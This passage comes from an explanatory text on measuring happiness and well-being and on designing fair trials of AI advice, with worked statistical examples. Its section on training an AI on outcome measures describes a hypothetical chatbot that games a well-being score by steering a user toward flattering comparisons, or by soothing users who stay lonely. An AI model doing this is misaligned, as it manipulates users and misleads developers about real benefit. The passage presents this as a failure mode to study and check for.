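Researchers who choose happiness as the outcome still have to turn people's answers into numbers. Two lengths can be added by laying planks end to end, but no comparable procedure adds one person's happiness to another's. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* explains that the psychologist Stanley Stevens got round this by redefining measurement as assigning numbers to things according to a rule. The rule for happiness surveys is usually that happier answers get higher numbers, but many different sets of numbers would satisfy it.

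Suppose ten people who moved to a city and ten who stayed at home say how happy they are.

| | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy | Average if answers score 2, 1, 0 | Average if answers score 4, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Stayed | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

*A made-up example.*

With the usual scoring, the stayers are happier on average. But if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is three times as big as the step below it, the movers are happier. Both scorings keep the answers in the right order, and we can't tell from the answers which is correct.

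Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem is much more general and can arise even when one group gives better answers throughout. Each answer covers a range of happiness, since two people who both say "pretty happy" may not be equally happy. Researchers who allow for this have to estimate how happiness is distributed within and beyond the categories, and their estimates depend on which scale they assume.

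Moving to Opportunity was an American experiment that used a lottery to give some poor families a chance to move to better-off neighbourhoods. Slides by Bond and Lang give the following estimates for people who moved because of the programme and for comparable people in the control group.

| | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 26.2% | 56.4% | 17.4% |
| Control group | 24.2% | 47.0% | 28.8% |

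The movers look clearly happier. More of them gave the top answer and fewer gave the bottom one, so they come out ahead however one scores the three categories. But the ranking can still reverse:

1. Assume that everyone uses the categories in the same way, and put the boundaries of "pretty happy" at 0 and 1.
2. Fit a bell curve to each group. The movers get an average of 0.596 and a standard deviation of 0.635. The control group gets an average of 0.444 and a standard deviation of 0.794, so its members are less happy on average but differ more from each other.
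3. Replace each person's happiness x with e^(cx), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale.
4. Calculate the new average in each group, where μ is the old average and σ the standard deviation:

new average = e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

With c = 2, the movers average 7.4 and the control group 8.6. The control group now looks happier because its wider curve puts more people at the very top, where the new scale has the largest gaps between levels. The ranking reverses once c reaches about 1.3, when happiness is still distributed less unequally than American incomes. A scale that stretches the bottom instead would make the move look even better.

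In an appendix, Bond and Lang put nine well-known findings through similar tests and could reverse the usual conclusions. Nigeria ranks first among countries in average happiness on one scale and last on another. Some rescalings may be implausible, and Bond and Lang hope researchers can agree on which ones, so they don't conclude that happiness surveys are worthless.

Part of the Moving to Opportunity result doesn't depend on which numbers one gives the answers. The share of people who were "not too happy" was 11 points lower among the movers. The evidence that moving reduced symptoms of depression also remains, provided one accepts the clinical scales. Rescaling never changes who is in the middle of a group, so if the bell curves are right, the typical mover is still happier than the typical member of the control group.

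If someone could see that the bookkeeper would be very happy in the city and only pretty happy at home, they wouldn't need to know how big the difference was. Researchers can't see both lives, so they must compare averages, which depend on the size of such differences. The problem Bond and Lang describe therefore comes from using averages to make up for the missing counterfactual.

### Do the numbers predict what people do?

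Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether such measures carry real information by looking at what people did next. They used annual surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia, covering about 700,000 people or observations, in which people rated their satisfaction with their job, home, partner and health. They then checked who had changed job, moved house, separated or gone into hospital by the following year.

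Lower satisfaction went with a higher chance of leaving in all four areas and all three countries. This held when comparing the same person's answers in different years, so it isn't just that gloomy people move around more. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted behaviour better than a whole set of facts such as income, education and number of children. Some margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the figures were 0.091 and 0.089 on a measure of fit where 1 means perfect prediction.

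This is good evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but Bond and Lang don't think they are. In a 2014 draft, they had already accepted that happiness ratings go with good outcomes, but denied that this shows the steps between ratings are equal. Exam marks predict wages too, but this doesn't show that the difference between 40 and 50 marks is the same amount of knowledge as the difference between 80 and 90.

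Kaiser and Oswald have a stronger reply, because the relationship they found is close to a straight line. A person's chance of leaving rises by about as much when their score drops from 7 to 6 as when it drops from 5 to 4. This suggests that people space their answers fairly evenly, but doesn't prove it, because the chance of leaving may not change evenly with how satisfied people really are. Someone may put up with a dull job for years and then resign when it becomes slightly worse. Bond and Lang also warn in their draft that tying a happiness scale to one outcome, such as suicide, could give different results from tying it to another, and they ask why one wouldn't just measure the outcome.

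A researcher could reasonably accept a result that holds across a range of plausible scales and distrust one that depends on one particular scale. Kaiser and Oswald's evidence makes extreme rescalings less believable, at least for the satisfaction questions they studied. It doesn't show that people who quit their jobs were right to do so, since a man who rates his job 3 out of 10 may leave it for a worse one.

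### When people use the scale differently

Suppose the bookkeeper rates her life 7 before the move and 7 three years later. Perhaps nothing has changed. Or perhaps her life has improved, but she now has successful colleagues and expects more from a 7. Researchers who study quality of life among patients call this kind of change response shift. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, who set out an influential account of it in 1999, distinguish three forms:

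- **Recalibration**: she uses the numbers differently, so a life she once called a 7 is now a 5.
- **Changed priorities**: she cares less about money and more about free evenings.
- **Reconceptualisation**: she has come to think that a good life is a different sort of thing, say because "friendship" now means people she can call at midnight and used to mean people she went to school with.

Recalibration is a measurement problem. But if the bookkeeper's new priorities are her own, a desire theorist would say that her good has changed with them, and a researcher who "corrected" her answer would be erasing a real change in her good.

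Some evidence suggests that standards vary. When Bond and Lang had data with at least four answer categories, they could test the assumption that different groups, such as people of different ages, need the same level of happiness to give the top answer. They rejected it in every test, though the tests assume a particular family of curves. Kaiser and Oswald avoid some of the problem by comparing people with themselves, but a person's standards can change between surveys.

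Random assignment doesn't solve this problem either. If living in the city raises people's standards, only the movers will answer by those higher standards, so a real improvement could look like no improvement.

One check is to ask the bookkeeper after three years how she would now rate the life she had before. If she says 5, her life may have improved by two points while her standards rose. But she is relying on memory, and people's memories tend to be biased towards whatever they chose. Another check avoids this by having her rate the same short description of a fictional person before and after the move. If she gives that person a 7 the first time and a 5 the second, her standards have probably risen. This works only if she judges the fictional person by the standards she applies to herself.

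### How long to wait

Sam's chats improved students' mood on the day but had not reduced their loneliness by day 15. For larger decisions, the result can depend on when we measure. Suppose we could record the bookkeeper's average happiness each year in both lives.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Home | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |

*A made-up example.*

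After one year, the move looks like a disaster. After three, a questionnaire shows that she is happier in the city than she would have been at home. But a hedonist who adds up all three years would find that she is still three points worse off. If she goes on scoring 8 in the city and would have gone on scoring 7 at home, the two totals will be equal at the end of the sixth year. A study that measures her only at the end of year three would correctly find that she is now happier in the city, but would wrongly imply that she is better off over the three years as a whole.

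This problem is worse because people get used to things. A follow-up one month after a pay rise may record excitement that may be gone after two years. The later follow-up isn't automatically more accurate, because the excitement was real while it lasted.

Waiting longer doesn't always help either. The bookkeeper's father is in his seventies, and she may have two more years of lunches with him, or ten. In a forty-year study, those lunches would be a small part of any total that also included decades of higher pay and a bigger pension. She might think they should count for more because they can't happen later. A desire theorist might agree with her, while a simple hedonist would count an hour of pleasure the same at any age.

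### A measure for the occasion

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks researchers have made things harder by looking for one measure that suits every case. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), she argues that what people mean by well-being varies with the context. A nurse who asks a patient how he is doing after an operation wants to know about pain and nausea. An old friend asking the same question a month later wants to know about his marriage and his work, so the patient could truthfully say "fine" to one and "badly" to the other.

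Alexandrova favours theories about particular groups in particular circumstances, such as children or people caring for a sick relative, and measures based on those theories. A carer might be worn out and still find the work deeply worthwhile, so a general question about happiness could miss both. A measure for carers can include questions about sleep, isolation and whether they ever get a day off.

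Many studies of AI advice would improve if researchers measured the problem people asked about, such as sleep when people ask a chatbot how to sleep better, or debt when they ask about debt. Researchers would also have less need to settle what a good life is, because people who disagree about that mostly agree that insomnia is bad.

A good result on sleep supports only a claim about sleep. The bookkeeper's question involves her work, her father and where she belongs, so anyone designing a measure for people considering a move would still need to weigh these against each other. Tailoring also gives researchers more freedom to choose a measure that favours their product. They can reduce that risk by publishing the measure and the reasons for it before the trial.

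### Training an AI on the measure

Developers could also use an outcome measure to train an AI, rewarding it whenever users' scores go up. But a measure tends to become worse once people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Part of the trouble is chance. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a chatbot, none of which has any effect on well-being, and the typical random error in each test is 0.03 standard deviations. On average, the largest error will be about 2.5 times that, so the version that looks best will seem to raise well-being by about 0.075 standard deviations. A new trial of that version would usually expose the error.

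Repeating the trial with the same questionnaire wouldn't expose a chatbot that has learned to raise the score without helping, because the same gain would appear each time. Shortly before the questionnaire arrives, a chatbot trained only to raise life-satisfaction ratings could encourage the bookkeeper to compare herself with a cousin who has just lost his job. One trained on users' mood after each chat could learn to be soothing, as Sam was, while its users stayed lonely.

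Kaiser and Oswald found that satisfaction ratings predict behaviour, but no AI was trying to raise the ratings of the people they studied. Their finding doesn't rule out that an AI could raise people's ratings without making them more satisfied.

It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. Thinking about her cousin might only lead the bookkeeper to give higher ratings without being any more content. Or it might make her more content for months, though an objective-list theorist may then say that the AI has taught her to settle for less. Her scores could be identical in both cases.

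A developer can keep some measures out of training and use them as a check. For example, she could train a chatbot to improve users' mood, then measure their loneliness, their sleep and how often they see friends. Real help will often improve more than one of these measures, while a trick for improving one score is less likely to improve the others. But if she keeps discarding versions that do badly on the extra measures, those measures gradually become part of the target and stop working as a check.

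## What a test of "the AI knows better" would have to look like

Suppose a company claims that its AI judges people's good more accurately than they do. As evidence, it points to experts who approve of the AI's advice and users who are glad they took it. Both could be true of an AI that knows less about its users' good than they do. A fair test of the superiority claim has to meet five requirements:

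1. Researchers score both judgments against a standard that neither the AI nor the person sets, since a judge whose own answers are the standard can't lose.
2. They explain why that standard tracks the person's good, and do so before they see any results.
3. The AI and the person each record a judgment in advance, without seeing the other's.
4. Both have the same information, as far as possible.
5. The researchers compare them on the cases where they disagree.

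A standard that is both independent of the bookkeeper and convincingly linked to her good is hard to find. If desire theorists are right, her good depends partly on what she values, so a standard that ignores her values may miss it. One compromise is to let her set the weights and then judge the results by those weights. She might say in advance that time with her father counts twice as much as pay, and researchers would later record how often she saw him and what she earned. The AI could then beat her at predicting outcomes, for example if she wrongly expected to visit him every month, but the test could not show that her weights were wrong. If the AI claims that she cares too much about her father, only a standard based on a theory of well-being could test that claim, and she may reject the theory.

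The researchers also have to record what she thinks is better for her, not just what she chooses. If she stays for her father's sake but believes the city would be better for her, she and the AI agree about what is better for her. A researcher who looked only at her choice would wrongly count this as a disagreement.

The AI and the person need equal information, because otherwise the AI can do better just by knowing more facts. Suppose it recommends the city because firms like her current employer are closing. Hearing this from anyone might have changed her mind, so the AI's success would be weak evidence of better judgment. Researchers could give her a plain list of the facts behind the AI's answer, without the answer, and let the AI ask her any questions. Both would then record a second judgment. If the share of people who disagree with the AI fell from 30% to 12%, most of the disagreements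 would have been about facts. The information would still not be quite equal, because the AI would know her feelings only from her description.

The British trial of personal advice did not record what participants would have done without the AI, and Levitt's coin-toss study had no adviser, so neither meets all five requirements.

### Why disagreements matter so much

Suppose 1,000 people each face a choice between two options. Each person writes down which would be better, and so does the AI. They agree in 700 cases and disagree in 300. In those 300, following the AI would bring 0.2 standard deviations more well-being, on average, than following the person's own judgment.

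Researchers could toss a coin for all 1,000 people to decide whose judgment each one follows. But in 700 cases the coin makes no difference, so the average effect is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.06

The number of people a trial needs in each group depends on the size of the effect, d:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

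| Who gets a coin toss | Average effect | People per group | People to question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.06 | about 4,360 | about 8,720 |
| Only those who disagree with the AI | 0.2 | about 390 | about 2,600 |

Including everyone shrinks the effect to 30% of its size, which multiplies the number of people needed by about 11. Researchers who randomize only the people who disagree with the AI still have to question 2,600 people to find enough of them, but have to follow only about 780 for months or years. The same arithmetic makes the British trial's result less discouraging for AI. An average gain of 0.04, about the largest consistent with its data, could reflect a gain of 0.13 among people who disagreed with the AI, if they made up 30% of the sample and all followed its advice.

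These numbers hold if everyone obeys the coin. If the coin changed the behaviour of only about 12% of people, as Levitt's did on important decisions, the difference between the groups would fall to about 0.024, and each group would need roughly 27,000 people.

The researchers should also report results separately for people the AI told to make a change and people it told to stay put. Suppose there are 150 in each group, and following the AI produces a gain of 0.4 standard deviations in the first and none in the second. The average gain is still 0.2, but a fixed rule of always making the change would do just as well, as it would have for Levitt's undecided volunteers. If the AI can tell who should change and who should stay put, following its advice should produce gains in both groups.

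### A contest between judges and an algorithm

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial with some of these features. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature or to require cash bail. A simple algorithm made a recommendation based on the person's age and criminal history, and the researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw it. When the judge didn't see it, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher.

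Nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it, but random assignment still makes it possible to compare error rates. Suppose each group has 100 cases, and the same unknown number, N, would behave well if released. A judge makes an error by releasing someone who reoffends or by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well.

| | Released and behaved | Released and reoffended | Errors |
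|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 44 | 6 | 6 + (N − 44) = N − 38 |
| Judge with algorithm | 50 | 10 | 10 + (N − 50) = N − 40 |

*A made-up example.*

Whatever N is, the judge makes two fewer errors with the algorithm. In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, the range showed that it would have made more errors than the judge about who would miss court dates or commit violent crimes, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved.

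Researchers can't use this method to count how often the bookkeeper or her AI is right about her good. Whether a bail decision is right depends on what the person would do if released, but whether the bookkeeper's decision is right depends on how her life would go under each option. Researchers can still compare the average well-being of people who follow their own judgment with that of people who follow the AI's, though this is less informative. The people arrested in Dane County didn't know whether the judge had seen the algorithm's recommendation, whereas the bookkeeper would know whose judgment she was following, and that could affect the outcome.

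### Trials that let some patients choose

Everyone who disagrees with the AI and then has to follow it gets the option she had rejected. She may resent it or put less effort into it, so the AI's option could turn out badly even if the AI was right. Medical researchers have measured how much such preferences matter, with a design that Delevry and Le (2019), in *Effect of Treatment Preference in Randomized Controlled Trials*, explain. One lottery decides which patients may choose between two treatments, A and B. A second lottery assigns a treatment to everyone else. As *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* points out, researchers can't, without lying, assign people to a treatment at random and also have them choose it, so they need separate groups. The benefit of choosing is then

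½ × [(average of those who chose A + average of those who chose B) − (average of those assigned A + average of those assigned B)]

Suppose half of the choosers pick therapy and improve by 10 points, and the other half pick medication and improve by 8. Patients assigned to therapy improve by 8 points on average, and those assigned to medication by 7. The benefit of choosing is ½ × [(10 − 8) + (8 − 7)] = 1.5 points.

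The trial also shows how much people improve with a treatment they didn't want, even if nobody asks them what they wanted. The first lottery made the groups alike, so about half of the patients assigned to therapy would have chosen it and presumably improved by 10. For the average to be 8, the other half must have improved by 6. The same reasoning gives 6 points for people who wanted therapy and got medication. Getting the preferred treatment is therefore worth 4 points to those who want therapy and 2 to those who want medication, or 3 on average. This is twice the benefit of being able to choose, because half of the assigned patients got the treatment they wanted by chance.

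Delevry and Le combined four such trials and found that patients who could choose did better by 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.28. In trials with this design, getting the preferred treatment improved outcomes by 0.27 standard deviations, again about twice as much. This second estimate fell to 0.18 when they added trials that asked patients for their preference and then ignored it.

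Delevry and Le left out four weight-loss trials, partly because the results varied enormously with them included. In one of these trials, people who got the diet they preferred lost significantly less weight than people who didn't. Delevry and Le also wrote that letting patients choose should, at worst, make no difference, and they suspected flaws in the trials that found otherwise. That expectation is a poor reason to set a result aside, because people may well choose badly, and such trials are a way to find out whether they do.

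Later evidence is mixed. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit of 0.17 standard deviations for depression, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. But this figure combines trials that offered a choice with trials that only recorded preferences. Of the seven trials that randomised patients to choose or not, three found a benefit for depression and four found none. In a review of 29 trials summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, patients who received their preferred therapy were 38% less likely to drop out, but their depression did not improve more. So there is better evidence that people stick with a treatment they wanted than that they recover more.

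These trials compare a patient's choice with a lottery. A small advantage over a lottery could mean that patients know a little about what suits them, or just that they like being asked. It could also mean that the treatments were about equally good for most people, which would leave little for any adviser to add. *The POSE study* describes a trial in which 291 inpatients got a treatment chosen either carefully by a clinical team or by lottery, and reports no overall difference in how the two groups fared.

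In a test of AI advice, people may do worse just because they got an option they didn't want. If that effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, an AI whose advice was really 0.2 better would appear no better than the people it advised. *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* notes that most outcomes in mental health trials are self-reported, and disappointed patients may give more negative answers even if they aren't doing worse. But *Taking a chance* reports that in one weight-loss trial, preferences also affected weight, cholesterol and insulin, so objective measures wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Disappointment also isn't the whole explanation, because in *Patients' preferences within randomised trials*, which combined eight trials on musculoskeletal problems, patients who got their preferred treatment did 0.16 standard deviations better than patients who had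 no preference.

Researchers should count this disappointment if they want to know whether a person should obey an AI against her own judgment, because she would feel it. But it distorts a test of who judged the options better, because she wouldn't have been disappointed if the AI had convinced her.

### An average advantage is not knowledge of one person

Suppose the trial succeeds, and the 300 people who disagreed with the AI would gain 0.2 standard deviations on average by following it. Every one of them might gain 0.2, or 180 might gain a full standard deviation while 120 lose one, which also averages 0.2. In the second case, the AI would be wrong about two in five of them. We can't tell from the averages which is true, because each person either follows the AI or doesn't, and we see only that outcome.

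Assuming either extreme would be a mistake. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* warns that differences in how people respond to a treatment can be very probable without having been demonstrated, and calls for more trials that randomise at several points.

Researchers can check whether following the AI helps people more when it is more confident. If people gain 0.5 standard deviations by following the AI when it was 90% sure and nothing when it was 55% sure, its confidence at least indicates which groups of people it judges well. The bookkeeper would then know that the AI tends to be right about people like her, though she might still be an exception.

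For reversible choices, researchers can run a trial within one person. Suppose the bookkeeper sleeps badly. She thinks an evening run would help, and the AI recommends a morning one. She tries each for a week, in random order, and repeats the pair of weeks until she has done six pairs. If she sleeps better with the morning run in all six, that is good evidence that it works better for her. If the timing made no difference, the same option would win all six pairs only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶).

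This works when effects appear within a week and fade soon after. Even then, she knows which routine she is following, so her expectations may affect her sleep. Similarly, she could test part of the job offer by renting a room in the city for a month. She would learn about the commute and the noise, but very little about what it is like to have lived there for ten years.

She could also test the AI itself on small decisions. Suppose they disagree about 40 of them in a year, such as whether to go to a party. Each time, she flips a coin to choose whose view to follow, and later rates how things went. With 20 decisions on each side, the formula above gives a smallest reliably detectable effect of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the trial would miss all but a very large advantage. Even if the AI did well, its skill at small decisions may not carry over to large ones, such as where she should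 live.

### Agreement among standards

Every standard has faults, but several together might be more trustworthy. If career counsellors, a thousand strangers and the bookkeeper, looking back, all favoured the move, and scores on a loneliness scale supported it too, that agreement would be hard to ignore.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave the classic account of when such agreement counts as evidence. They argued that psychologists validate a measure by showing that it agrees with measures of the same quality obtained by independent methods. Two similar questionnaires may agree only because they share faults. To check for this, researchers measure several qualities by several methods and compare the correlations. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated .74 with their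 ratings of the child's honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may mostly have been rating how much they liked each child.

The bookkeeper's answers could have the same problem. If her ratings of her job, health and friendships all go up together, her life may have improved in all three, or she may want to believe that the move was right. Her later verdict and her life-satisfaction score are hardly independent, because she supplies both. Counsellors and strangers have absorbed many of the same ideas about careers, and so has an AI trained on what such people write.

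Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree. They pointed out that when methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise, including those meant to show validity. It is still difficult to separate the quality being measured from the method used to measure it. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which proposes an updated version of their approach, says that researchers don't agree on the best statistical model for it.

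To see how much a shared bias can matter, suppose each standard picks the better of two options in 80% of cases. In one version, the standards make their mistakes independently. In the other, a shared bias makes them all wrong in the same 15% of cases, and their remaining mistakes are independent.

| Standards that all agree | Chance they are right if mistakes are independent | Chance they are right with the shared prejudice |
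|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 76% |

With the shared prejudice, three standards that agree are barely more reliable than one, and ten that agree are less reliable. Each standard is occasionally wrong for reasons of its own, so all ten are rarely right together, but the shared prejudice can easily make them all wrong.

A researcher therefore gains more from a few standards that are likely to be wrong in different ways. For the bookkeeper, these might be her own verdict, her sister's account of how she is doing, and travel records showing how often she visits her father. Her sister may be biased against the move, but that bias wouldn't affect the travel records.

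### Catching errors without an answer key

Researchers can sometimes show that a judge is wrong, without knowing the right answer, by finding a contradiction in its judgments. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose this for AI systems whose answers are hard to verify, such as a chess program that plays better than any human or a model that predicts future events. They ask a system several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. They found contradictions in every area they tested.

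The job offer allows many such checks. If the city job pays a third more, staying means earning a quarter less than she would in the city, and an AI should give the same advice under either description. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that she will be lonely in her first winter away, it can't also think there is only a 30% chance that she will be lonely at some point in her first year. And if the only new information is that rents in the city are higher than she thought, it should not favor the move more strongly than before.

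Suppose an AI gets 100 cases, each in two equivalent wordings, and reverses its advice in 20 of them. Unless the two options are equally good, one answer in each of those 20 pairs must be wrong. So at least 20 of its 200 answers, or 10%, are wrong, even though nobody knows which ones.

But the other 80 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anything from 10% to 90%. An AI that always recommended the better-paid job would never contradict itself, but it would be wrong about everyone who should have turned that job down. Developers can also make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. Fluri and colleagues note that averaging several of a model's outputs can help with consistency, but averaging won't correct a model's tendency to overrate careers.

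People contradict themselves too. Thomas, the patient who would have accepted or refused an operation depending on what his doctor stressed, would fail this kind of check. Someone who reversed her judgment in 40 of 100 pairs would be wrong in at least 40 of her 200 judgments, or 20%. An AI that never reversed its advice could still be wrong more often than she is.

Researchers also need to be sure that two descriptions are equivalent. If the bookkeeper writes about her father in her first sentence, he may be on her mind more than if she adds him as an afterthought. An AI that gives different advice in the two cases may be responding to that difference.

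### Choices that a coin shouldn't decide

If the bookkeeper is miserable in the city, she can come home, although she will have lost her old job and some time with her father. Nobody can undo having a child, so it would be wrong to choose by coin flip who becomes a parent, even if some people volunteered.

Randomising disagreements raises an ethical problem even for less drastic choices. Levitt's volunteers couldn't make up their minds, so in their own view they risked little by tossing a coin. People who disagree with an AI do have an opinion, and the trial would ask them to accept an even chance of doing what they think is worse for them. Many will refuse. Johnson and colleagues describe a trial for young people with early signs of anorexia, in which carers strongly preferred family-based treatment. Refusals to be randomised rose to 75%, and the researchers had to add a group that received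 the treatment of their choice. In a trial of AI advice, the people who agreed to a coin toss would mostly be those who didn't mind much either way. Good results for them would be weak evidence about people who are sure that the AI is wrong.

Researchers could randomise the advice instead. Everyone records a judgment, researchers choose by lottery who sees the AI's judgment, and everyone then makes their own decision. No one has to do anything she thinks is bad for her, but the trial becomes much larger. If the advice changes the decisions of 30% of those who disagree with it, and each person who changes gains 0.2 standard deviations, the average effect is 0.06 again. Each group again needs about 4,360 people, but now all of them must have disagreed with the AI. Researchers would have to question about 29,000 people to find enough of them. The result would also apply only to people whom the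 AI could persuade.

An easier option is to let people make their own choices and test forecasts. Before the bookkeeper decides, she and the AI could each predict how often she would see her father and how lonely she would be, in the city and at home. Researchers can later check both sets of predictions for the path she chooses. This would work for parenthood too, as long as the predictions are about events and not about whether she will be glad.

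If the AI's forecasts proved more accurate than people's own, that would be a good reason to ask it what life in the city would be like. But its predictions about the path a person didn't take would remain untested. If the bookkeeper stays at home because she wrongly expects to be lonely in the city, neither she nor the researchers will find out that she was wrong.
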